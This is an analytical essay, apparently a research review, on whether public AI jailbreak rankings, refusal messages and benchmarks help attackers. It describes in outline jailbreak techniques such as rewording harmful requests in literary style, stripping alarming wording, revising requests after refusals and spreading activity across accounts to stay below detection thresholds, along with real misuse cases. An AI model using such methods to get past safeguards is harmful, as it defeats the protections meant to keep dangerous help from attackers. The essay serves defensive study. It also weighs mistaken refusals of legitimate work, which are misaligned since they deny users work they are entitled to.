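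Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do badly in these comparisons. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they fared worst in Gray Swan's tests. Artificial Analysis runs them without the separate safety filters a company might add, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. FAR.AI's leaderboard includes only models that companies host themselves, so the weakest model on it may have much stronger safeguards than the weakest one available.

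The rankings also differ on which models are weakest. 0DIN's *LLM Rankings* scores models against jailbreaks that researchers have confirmed. In one version, 36% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 34% against Grok 4.20 and 18% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, the next OpenAI model in its tests. An attacker who followed 0DIN might start with an OpenAI model, which one who followed FAR.AI would leave until last. 0DIN's own order has also changed. In the earlier *LLM Security Rankings*, two Meta models headed the list of the most frequently jailbroken families. Neither is in the top five of the other version, where Grok comes first.

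In the invented example of four AI systems, the harm from publication depended on how closely attackers followed the published scores. Conflicting rankings should make attackers follow any one score less closely, but may also confuse buyers, who, like attackers, need to know which model is safer.

### Did low-ranked developers improve?

xAI's next releases give some sign of improvement. On 1 September 2026, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) announced that Grok 4.6 was the strongest model in an independent test of refusing disguised biological hazards while still completing routine biology work. LatchBio, the company that ran the test, does not use FAR.AI's method, so the two results are not directly comparable. In F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking by a security vendor, a still later model called Grok 4.7 High stood third with a score of 93.31, and rising.

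Five weeks passed between FAR.AI's leaderboard and the announcement about Grok 4.6. In the invented example, a repair that fast would have made publication worthwhile unless nearly every attacker went straight to the weakest system. But Grok had already improved in biology, and only in biology, between versions 4.3 and 4.5, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in 4.5. Timm and colleagues tested both versions by mid-July, before the leaderboard existed, so publication can't explain that improvement. A fair test of publication's effect would rerun the same attacks on Grok 4.6 or 4.7 in chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyber.

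It is also unclear whether Google's safeguards have improved. On Gray Swan's chemical test, attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon about four times as often as against GPT-6.2 Astra, so Google still trailed OpenAI. But this result can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's result for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, because FAR.AI used different attacks and counted a different kind of success.

Developers also strengthen safeguards for reasons unrelated to any ranking. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts at Britain's AI Security Institute broke every system they tested, but that the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. This was well before FAR.AI's leaderboard. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a public tracker of refusals on biological questions. Its scores change from one day to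 the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. A score from July may therefore mislead both attackers and buyers by August, and a researcher who compares two releases can't assume that a published score caused the difference.

In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI says that its testing of GPT-5 and the disclosure of its persuasion benchmark led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. The benchmark measures how often a model agrees to try to persuade people of harmful or extreme ideas. FAR.AI later tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* and found that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had got worse. Publication may well have prompted Google to make a fix, but it did not prevent the decline in later Gemini models.

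FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its leaderboard report before the public release, to correct errors and improve security. If Grok's weak areas did get better after July, xAI could have been responding to the private report, embarrassment over the public one or both.

### Which models real attackers used

The most detailed recent record of misuse is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, fraud, influence campaigns and work on weapons. The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model, none involved Fable or the still more capable Mythos models.

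One would expect this if attackers avoided the best-protected models, and Anthropic says the safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But Fable 5 launched only on 9 June 2026, according to GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, so people could have misused it for less than a third of the nine-month period. Access was also restricted for part of that time. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government had asked Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

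FAR.AI's ranking can explain even less of the pattern. It came out about a month before the period ended, when most of the operations were probably already under way. It also gave attackers no reason to prefer Opus, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Opus 4.8 either.

Many of these attackers did not need a universal jailbreak because they asked for code, translations, news articles, job descriptions and help understanding unfamiliar systems, all of which ordinary customers also request. A leaderboard that measures how hard it is to get help with weapons and hacking gives little information about requests like these.

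The report does show attackers trying hard to use a model from a highly ranked company. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal's stated goal was to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen attempts failed. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. The scheme depended on demand for Claude specifically. Some customers presumably did not know which model was answering them, so they could not have followed a ranking.

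An attacker whose request is refused may change the request instead of switching models. A Russian-speaking operator running propaganda in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator rewrote the story around anonymous sources. Anthropic could see that change because it happened on its own service, but it probably would never have known if the operator had taken the original request to a competitor.

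OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 also describes attackers who used more than one model. This supports FAR.AI's premise that people move between models, but the report doesn't show whether these attackers had read a ranking or were trying to get around a refusal. People also combine models for ordinary reasons. For example, a French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report had AI agents check findings from different models.

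### Criminals who read about flaws

One case in Anthropic's report comes closer to showing criminals using other people's security findings. It involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to release it. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, often through platforms such as HackerOne. One of the attackers appeared to scrape bug-bounty submissions for information during attacks on specific companies. The attacker also claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

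If Anthropic's interpretation is right, at least one capable criminal uses other people's vulnerability reports as a source of leads. Such a person would probably also use a detailed account of how to break a model they needed. However, the submissions described flaws in companies' software, and a specific flaw is far more useful to an attacker than an average score. The main worry about leaderboards is also that they influence which target an attacker chooses, but this attacker had already chosen the targets and could have used the submissions to choose a method.

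### Sharing methods without a leaderboard

Extremist groups were using several AI models before the 2026 rankings existed. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They described using six AI products, and the group's uses included planning attacks and working on explosives. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, the study covers 2023 and 2024, though one member described use as recently as 2025.

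Juelich's findings suggest that attackers can find compliant models on their own. She urges developers to test their systems against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that the Islamic State has offered training in getting past safeguards since 2023. The interviews rely on former members' memories, and safeguards have changed a great deal since then. Even so, the interviews are good evidence that word of mouth can give attackers much of the information a leaderboard might.

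Two employees of Moonshot, which works against online threats, told the German broadcaster DW that extremists had Telegram channels devoted to AI. Members shared prompts and links to conversations, worked out together how to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A tip from such a channel is more useful than a model's rank because it includes a method another member has already tried. A ranking would be most useful to people outside these groups, who have no one to ask.

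Groups like these may also be slow to change their habits. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that most terrorist groups innovate little because failed experiments set them back and their existing methods work well enough. A group that has trained its members to use one chatbot might stay with it even if a rival chatbot's safeguards score worse.

### Price, capability and access

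Price affects an attacker's choice of model, as the shared subscriptions suggest, but many criminals avoid paying. Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to connect to a model. Affiliates of ShinyHunters who found such keys during a break-in switched their own work to the victim's account, in one case for about three weeks. These attackers used whatever model the victim had paid for, so a count of the models they used would partly measure which keys companies had left exposed.

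Attackers also care about a model's capability, which they can't infer from weak safeguards. Davies found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with capability explaining about 10% of the variation between models. So some capable models are easy to break, and a ranking can help an attacker find them. An attacker who needs only simple help can use almost any model.

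For many purposes, attackers may not need to look for a weak model. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes covert tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards of four major platforms and obtained plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that this took less than 12 hours on each platform. The GAO had picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026.

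The GAO ran its tests in the spring, before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's results for those models. One successful conversation also doesn't show that a model has a universal jailbreak. But someone who wants one plan doesn't need an attack that works on 75% of requests in a whole area. For that person, the differences between the four companies may matter much less than they appear to on the leaderboard.

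Open-weight models give attackers another option. Davies reported that the institute found them 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, which examines terrorists' use of AI, treats the ease of removing refusals from such models as a separate problem. It describes a pilot test of major closed and open models in which almost a third of responses gave meaningful help. An attacker with suitable hardware can also avoid account bans and monitoring by running a model at home. If attackers left the well-protected hosted models for these reasons, they would seem to be responding to a ranking even if none of them had seen one.

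### Can the effect of publication be isolated?

None of these sources isolates the effect that publishing a ranking has on which model attackers choose. Anthropic's report comes closest to recording those choices, but it has no comparison with other companies and covers only about a month after FAR.AI's launch. It also describes only the most notable cases the company found, so it can't show how common each kind of misuse was. The Cambridge interviews cover a period before the rankings. The tests by FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis measure how well models resist testers, who don't choose their targets the way criminals do.

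Comparing companies' threat reports wouldn't solve the problem, because companies differ in how much misuse they detect. Suppose two developers each face 1,000 attempts at serious misuse. The first detects 80% and the second 20%, so they report 800 and 200. The better-monitored model would appear to attract four times as many attempts. If the second developer improved its monitoring after a bad ranking, its count would rise just when we would expect the ranking to attract attackers.

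To test whether a ranking redirects attackers, a before-and-after count of attempts would have to include failed ones and use the same detection method throughout. If attempts rose by 20% on the high-ranked models and 50% on the low-ranked ones, the low-ranked models would have about 25% more attempts than if they had followed the same trend as the high-ranked ones (1.5/1.2 = 1.25). That excess would be an estimate of the ranking's effect, provided that nothing else had made the low-ranked models more attractive.

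FAR.AI published its leaderboard in July 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI made GPT-5.6 public on 9 July. Grok 4.5 was also new that month, so a rise in attacks on Grok in August could have come from curiosity about a new model rather than from the leaderboard. Two of the December rankings came out on the same day, which would make their effects hard to separate. All the December rankings are only a few days old, too recent for attackers to have left much of a record.

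Several companies would have to share their data for such a study, or an evaluator could randomly delay publishing some results. Delays of a few weeks might be long enough to detect a quick shift among attackers, though developers would want to see the unpublished results immediately.

### The case for ranking, and the case against

The main argument for a public ranking is that it gives developers a reason to fix known weaknesses. Competitors already use defences against every class of attack that succeeded in FAR.AI's tests, so a developer that did badly can't claim that its weaknesses can't be fixed. xAI's announcement about Grok 4.6 suggests that the company values a good public result, since it would otherwise have little reason to advertise one. The randomised spam experiment is stronger evidence because it separated the effect of publication from that of a private report.

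Rankings also let buyers compare products from different companies, which matters because a model can improve greatly on a weak predecessor and still be behind its rivals. FAR.AI wants governments to use its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in public purchasing, in deciding which models need more testing, and in international agreements. To meet the standard, a model must resist widely accessible static attacks. An attacker could break a model that fails with methods that other companies already block, though passing doesn't certify that a model is secure.

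An attacker can likewise read a failure as a sign that ordinary methods will work. The danger is greatest when the model is capable, easy to reach and slow to improve. It also depends on who reads the ranking. FAR.AI is concerned about the few people who want help with weapons that could kill many others, and even one of them who finds a weak model sooner could do more harm than hundreds of petty fraudsters. Such a case would barely change average figures for misuse.

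Evaluators can avoid naming the weakest model. The GAO reported its results under the labels Platform A to Platform D, and MLCommons removed the names from its jailbreak results for 39 systems, none of which received a security grade better than "Good". Both could warn the public that safeguards are unreliable without directing attackers to a particular product. But anonymous results don't help buyers choose between products, and they put little public pressure on developers.

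The argument for naming models is stronger when a company hosts the model than when people can download it. The host can add a filter that protects every later conversation. With an open-weight model, a bad score can warn buyers and influence the next release, but the developer can't fix the copies that attackers already have. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis rank both kinds of model.

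## What do refusals and detection results teach an attacker?

An attacker who never looks at a leaderboard still gets feedback, because the system responds to every attempt. The attacker learns from a refusal that the request reached a boundary, and may also learn which one if the refusal comes with an explanation.

A published score is an average over other people's attempts on one date, and it becomes outdated when the developer changes the safeguards. An attacker who is refused learns how the current version handles their own request, so they notice a fix on their next attempt. But each attempt takes time and shows the developer what the attacker wants, whereas reading a leaderboard gives the developer no warning.

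### How much a refusal reveals

A response that can only be "blocked" or "allowed" carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. Twenty such responses could in principle distinguish about a million possibilities. Responses carry less information when the attacker can predict them. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, the average response carries about 0.08 bits. A message that names one of eight equally likely reasons for a block adds three bits, as much as about 37 of those responses.

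In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tracked an automated attacker that rewrites its request after each refusal. Of the attacks that eventually got past an input filter, 12% did so on the first attempt, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and all of them by the fifth. The last figure is 100% only because the count leaves out attacks that never succeeded. The largest group (44%) succeeded on the fourth attempt. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the largest group would have succeeded on the first, when the most attacks remained, so the later requests were probably better. The study had no comparison attacker that ignored the refusals, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reading them.

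A persistent attacker can defeat a filter by learning only whether it blocked each input. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the UK AI Security Institute beat two of the strongest filters then in use this way, with an automated attack that took hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Messages that attackers can read

In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm explanations do when an attacker reads them. They studied AI agents that use tools on a person's behalf, for example to make payments or edit a calendar. A guardrail checks each action before the agent carries it out. When the guardrail rejects an action, it sends a message that the agent can use to try something else.

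In the study's main setting, the user is honest and the attacker sits between the user and the agent. The attacker can alter the user's messages and the results that tools return, and can read everything the agent reads, including rejection messages, but not the guardrail's private reasoning. The guardrail has a copy of the user's original request that the attacker can't change.

In one example, a user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment after a notice from the landlord. An attacker has added a line to the notice redirecting the money to another account, and the guardrail rejects the resulting payment. If the guardrail sends only a fixed refusal, the attacker learns little, but the agent gives up and the payment goes uncorrected. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two records, the attacker knows what to fake. A better message states that the user asked to change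 the amount, not the recipient. This lets the agent correct the payment without giving the attacker a condition to meet.

Man and colleagues developed rules for writing such messages by having language models compete. One model attacked and read every rejection, while another revised the guardrail's written rules after seeing which attacks had succeeded and which legitimate tasks had failed. Training used 65 pairs of tasks, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same setting. They then froze the rules and tested them on 474 other scenarios with honest users, against a different attacking model. They ran each scenario five times and counted a goal as achieved if any run achieved it.

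| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Learned rules | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

The hand-written rules forbade the guardrail from revealing how it detected attacks or suggesting steps that an attacker could satisfy just by making a claim. Explanations written under these rules still raised attack success by 9 points, and raised legitimate task completion under attack by only 1.5 points. With the learned rules, attack success stayed close to its level with the fixed message, and legitimate task completion rose by 9.8 points.

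### How far the FORK results go

The 9-point increase is about three times its standard error if we treat the scenarios as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 0.8-point gap between the learned rules and the fixed message is too small to measure with 474 scenarios. The learned rules might not reduce security at all, or they might reduce it by nearly 7 points.

It is harder to show that the damage came from the attacker reading the explanations. Man and colleagues compare the 9-point rise in the main test with another benchmark, whose attackers never see the messages, where explanations raised attack success only from 1.2% to 2.7%. But attacks rarely succeeded on that benchmark with either guardrail, and the proportional increase was larger than in the main test. Better evidence comes from a variation in the training, in which the attacker saw a fixed phrase in place of each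 message. The finished guardrail then let 39.5% of attacks through, no better than with the hand-written rules.

Training also changed which actions the guardrail rejected, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the messages. To measure that effect, Man and colleagues used a stronger model as the guardrail, kept the learned rules for decisions and changed only the messages. Replacing the fixed message with learned ones raised the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success barely changed (22.6% to 22.1%). This is the study's best evidence that a message can help the user without helping the attacker.

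However, all the attackers were language models. A person, or a program with time to search for weaknesses in this particular guardrail, might make better use of the messages. Man and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they ran each version of the training only once.

The main setting also differs from ordinary chatbot misuse, where the person asking is the attacker and there is no honest request for the message to refer back to. The study did test dishonest users, and the learned rules let 15% to 35% of their attacks succeed, depending on the agent and the guardrail model, compared with 55% to 77% without a guardrail. But that test included no legitimate tasks, so it can't show whether the benefits of informative refusals outweigh their drawbacks when the guardrail doesn't know if a user is honest.

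### What silence costs

In five runs of a rent scenario like the one above, both the fixed-message guardrail and the learned one rejected a faulty payment change every time. The agent then made the correct change in four of the five runs with the learned messages, but in none with the fixed message.

People whose requests a model refuses by mistake have a similar problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra might flag legitimate activity as cyber misuse. A security engineer who gets no reason for a refusal can't tell whether to narrow the request, apply for special access or complain. Not knowing the reason also makes the refusal hard to contest. In June 2026, OpenAI asked users who wanted to contest repeated blocks to send its support team the exact safety message, the time and a short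 description of the task. If the message is the same for every kind of block, including it adds little to a complaint.

A guardrail's messages therefore affect two error rates: the share of legitimate users who give up after a mistaken rejection, and the share of attackers who eventually succeed after a correct one. Suppose a service rejects 1,000 requests a day, 980 from legitimate users and 20 from attackers. With a fixed message, 60% of the legitimate users give up and 10% of the attackers eventually succeed. With explanations, 30% of the legitimate users give up and 25% of the attackers succeed.

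| Message | Legitimate tasks lost | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 588 | 2 |
| Explanation | 294 | 5 |

Explaining refusals saves 294 tasks a day and allows 3 more attacks, so it is worthwhile if a successful attack does less harm than losing 98 tasks. If 200 of the 1,000 requests came from attackers, explanations would save 240 tasks and allow 30 more attacks, and the break-even point would fall to 8 lost tasks per attack. A service might reasonably explain its refusals about spam but not those about biological weapons.

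The hand-written rules in the FORK study did badly in a test where every session had an attacker. The share of tasks completed rose by 1.5 points, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose by 9. With those changes, the rules would be worth using only if a successful attack did less than a sixth as much harm as a failed task.

### Malware rebuilt until scanners missed it

Security products give attackers the same kind of feedback, since a scanner either flags a malicious file or lets it pass. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operation was consistent with public reports on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operators' AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until nothing flagged it, and the operators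 then used the new version in live operations.

A new detection rule used to slow attackers down because they had to rework their tools by hand. Suppose defenders need 5 days to detect a new version of malware, and attackers then need 20 days to replace it. Scanners recognise the current version on 20 days out of every 25, or 80% of the time. If AI agents cut those 20 days to one, scanners recognise it on one day in six, or about 17% of the time. The scanner is as good as before and would still do well in a test on last month's malware.

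Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, but says capable attackers can stay ahead of new detections "at least in theory". A single case from a well-resourced group doesn't show how common the practice is. The danger is greatest for static detection, which looks for known features of a file, because rebuilding a file does less to hide what the program does when it runs.

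### What developers disclose about their safeguards

An attacker can learn how a safeguard works from the developer's documents, without trying to get past it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of information about safeguards that a company might give to outside evaluators.

| Level | What the evaluator receives |
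|---|---|
| Minimal | Lists of the safeguards in place, the types of incident the company tracks and known vulnerabilities |
| Substantial | Error rates and thresholds of the filters, and the design of filters, monitors and refusal logic |
| Comprehensive | Direct access to the filters, the data used to train refusals (including adversarial prompts), and internal measures such as limits on employees' access |

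Each level of access helps evaluators find gaps, but the same material would help an attacker who obtained it. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, records of who opened what, and rooms or servers where evaluators work under supervision. They think such measures can probably contain the risk, but they base that judgement on practice in other industries, not on measurements of how often such material leaks.

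OpenAI's public disclosures are mostly at the minimal level, with a few figures from the next. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra names the layers of protection and gives refusal rates. The company describes its account of the safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which also contains details attackers might find useful. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for programmers, explains that customers may lose access once suspicious activity passes "certain thresholds", but doesn't state them.

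A threshold is usually more useful to an attacker than a refusal rate. If OpenAI announced that it reviewed any account with 20 flagged requests in a day, an attacker could stop at 19, much as families in the earlier school example bought just enough books to reach the cutoff. A refusal rate is an average over other people's attacks and doesn't identify a request that would get through. Evaluators still have a good reason to ask for thresholds, because they can use them to test whether harmful activity just below the limit goes unnoticed.

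### Vaguer and misleading replies

The simplest way to keep attackers from learning from refusals is to include less information in them. Some of OpenAI's products used to warn users that their conversations had several flags for possible cybersecurity or biological risk. Newer versions state only that the content can't be shown. In June, the company's help page also listed what could trigger an extra safety check, such as a high volume of recent risky requests. The July version, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, omits the list. OpenAI may only have wanted a shorter page, but the change gives both attackers and honest users less information about what triggers a check.

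Even when messages are vague, the attacker still learns whether the request succeeded. Zhao and colleagues tried to remove that signal too. When a model refuses, their system sends a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that an automated attacker stops trying. In tests with four attack methods and four sets of harmful requests, average attack success fell by 11 to 61 points, depending on the model.

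These attackers were automated and had no reason to suspect a trick. A person who tried to use the answer would discover that it was worthless, and an attacker who knew about the defence could check for it. The defence would also harm honest users, because those refused by mistake would get nonsense presented as help. Zhao and colleagues found no loss of usefulness, but they used a general test of following instructions, which is a poor measure of how the defence affects the sensitive but legitimate requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

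### Delayed action and account-level detection

A developer can also wait before acting, so that the attacker can't tell which request caused the response. In OpenAI's API, customers who exceed the unstated thresholds may temporarily lose access to the model, and they all see the same error code. In OpenAI's other products, the extra checks can slow replies, which gives the attacker a clue. But once an account has made many risky requests, the checks may run on everything it sends, including harmless questions, so the attacker can no longer trace a slow reply to one request.

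While the developer waits, the model may give harmful answers. OpenAI is less worried about a single harmful answer in biology, because it expects that an attacker would need tailored help with many steps. Waiting is riskier when one answer, such as a working cyberattack, could do serious damage. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, presumably because it has less history to review. This gives those customers, including any attackers among them, faster feedback.

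Account-level detection looks for patterns across many requests. UK AISI recommends this monitoring against automated attacks, and notes that developers would probably have banned an ordinary account that behaved like its testers' accounts. If a developer bans each account after 20 flagged requests, an attacker who needs 2,000 flagged attempts will need 100 accounts. A developer can also treat suspicious accounts differently without closing them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker who tests requests from a flagged account therefore learns about a stricter boundary than the one other users face.

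Attackers can get around this by spreading their work out. OpenAI's threat model includes people who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. Stolen credentials also help attackers hide, because the developer attributes the activity to the credentials' owner. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report worked entirely on stolen keys and rotated among them to blend in with the owners' normal traffic.

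Honest customers can lose access too. If a company that uses OpenAI's models doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off the whole organisation because of one user's suspicious activity. OpenAI also acknowledges that it sometimes flags legitimate security research, and these researchers are likely to trigger the checks repeatedly.

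## Do public benchmarks leave untested attacks effective?

In the cases so far, published figures became misleading when attackers moved towards a weakness, but developers can also make them misleading. A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule, and a developer who wants a better score will work on stopping the attacks it contains. If that work does little against other attacks, the score improves faster than the model's overall resistance, and attackers can switch to attacks the benchmark leaves out.

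Suppose attackers use two kinds of attack equally often, each kind succeeds 20% of the time, and the public benchmark covers only one of them. The developer trains the model until the covered kind succeeds only 2% of the time. If attackers carry on as before, 11% of their attempts succeed. If they all switch to the uncovered kind, 20% succeed, the same as before the training. But the training may also make the uncovered kind less effective. If its success rate falls to 8%, attackers who switch succeed much less often than before, though still four times as often as the 2% measured on the benchmark.

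### Familiar requests in unfamiliar wording

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's resistance depends on a request's wording. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, and had a language model rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles while keeping the harmful goal. They tested 31 models without follow-up messages, and three AI judges graded the answers by majority vote.

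The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, or 14 times as often. Success rates for the different styles ranged from 37% to 65%. Rewritten requests succeeded more often across the categories of harm and on every company's models, but the size of the gap varied. They succeeded 17% of the time on Anthropic's models, about 42% on OpenAI's, and more than 65% on those of several other companies.

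The rewritten requests also have the model analyze the text. This may distract it from the harmful goal, making the requests stronger attacks as well as less familiar ones. The 55% may overstate how much useful help an attacker would get, because the judges applied a looser standard than the four-out-of-five panel in Franco's study. But they applied the same standard to the original requests, so leniency can't easily explain a gap this large.

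*Intent Laundering* (2026) made a smaller change. It kept the intent of harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public test sets, but removed the alarming wording, which real attackers have no reason to include because it would give them away. Attack success rose sharply across ten models. The study concludes that models refuse largely because of the alarming wording, so these test sets make them look safer than they are.

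### Attacks that change during the test

In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that use real tools in isolated environments. In 46 of the tasks, the user directly asks for something harmful. The team ran these tasks once with fixed requests and once with an attacking model that rewrote each request after seeing the agent's response. An agent's score, out of 100, depends mostly on whether it avoided causing harm and partly on whether it recognised the attack.

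| Model | Score under fixed attacks | Score under evolving attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.0 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 79.7 |
| GLM-5 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4 | 80.8 |

Ten of the twelve models scored lower under evolving attacks, and the average score fell from 65 to 57. The ranking changed even more, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropping from second to ninth and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from sixth to first. An attacker who chose a target from the fixed-attack scores would have preferred Sonnet to DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek was the easier target for anyone able to revise their requests.

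With 46 tasks, each one is worth about two points, so small changes mean little. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and it may have favoured answers from Claude models. The large drops for DeepSeek and Qwen are harder to dismiss, and they show that fixed attacks were a weak test. The drops are unlikely to come from training on these tasks, which Li and colleagues had only just written.

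*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of Anthropic models, found a wider gap in relative terms. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded about 50 times as often as the static attacks against Opus 4.8, and about 140 times as often against Fable 5. Franco attributes the gap to safety training having largely closed the well-documented holes that static attacks use.

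Franco also tested a persuasive rewording that is sent as a single message and uses no feedback from the target. It succeeded 0.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.6% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Over the same upgrade, the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This pattern could appear if a developer concentrated on a known weakness and neglected another, but the study has no evidence about what Anthropic worked on. Franco also used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may have inflated the rise in persuasion's success rate, although a stronger attacker would not explain the improvement in child safety.

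### Overfitting or harder attacks?

Overfitting means that a model has learned the specific items in a test, or their style, instead of the general skill the test is meant to measure. Overfitting would make a model score worse on new items than on public ones, but it would also score worse if the new items were harder.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used public and newly written prompts to test ten filters that classify messages as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, near the middle of the ranking, fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

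These figures partly reflect the mix of prompts. The public set contained 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set contained 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A filter that lets almost everything through therefore scores much better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's score fell by 26 points, but Young's totals imply that it did poorly on both sets, catching about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's drop remains when only harmful prompts are counted, since it caught about 90% of those in the public set and at most 36% of those in the new one.

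Even that drop doesn't prove overfitting, because the new prompts were subtler and most placed the request in a plausible professional setting. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, which a filter might reasonably allow. Being public also doesn't seem to be enough to make a prompt easy to catch. The filters misjudged 57% of jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023, compared with 9% to 28% of prompts, depending on the category, in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Developers may train more on the standard sets, or those sets may be easier. Young acknowledges that the data can't settle this.

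Something similar happened with image classifiers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, recall that most improvised defences failed when other researchers retested them, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes a 2020 retest of more than 50 defended models. All but one proved less robust than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Many of the developers had just used attacks that were too weak, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that they had fitted their models to a public test.

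Talluri also describes a study that tested 16 image models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Against the most damaging attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. This supports the idea that attackers gain by using attacks a benchmark doesn't test, although altering the pixels of an image is a much narrower problem than rewording a request.

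An experiment could separate the two explanations. A tester would write 1,000 harmful requests in one style, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally hard for a model trained before publication. Suppose requests from either half succeed 20% of the time against such a model, and a year later the developer's new model complies with 5% of the public requests and 15% of the private ones. The 5-point drop on the private half is improvement that carried over to unseen requests, and the further 10-point drop on the public half comes from exposure to the test. If the tester then rewrote both halves in a new style and the success rate rose to 55% for each, exposure could not explain the increase.

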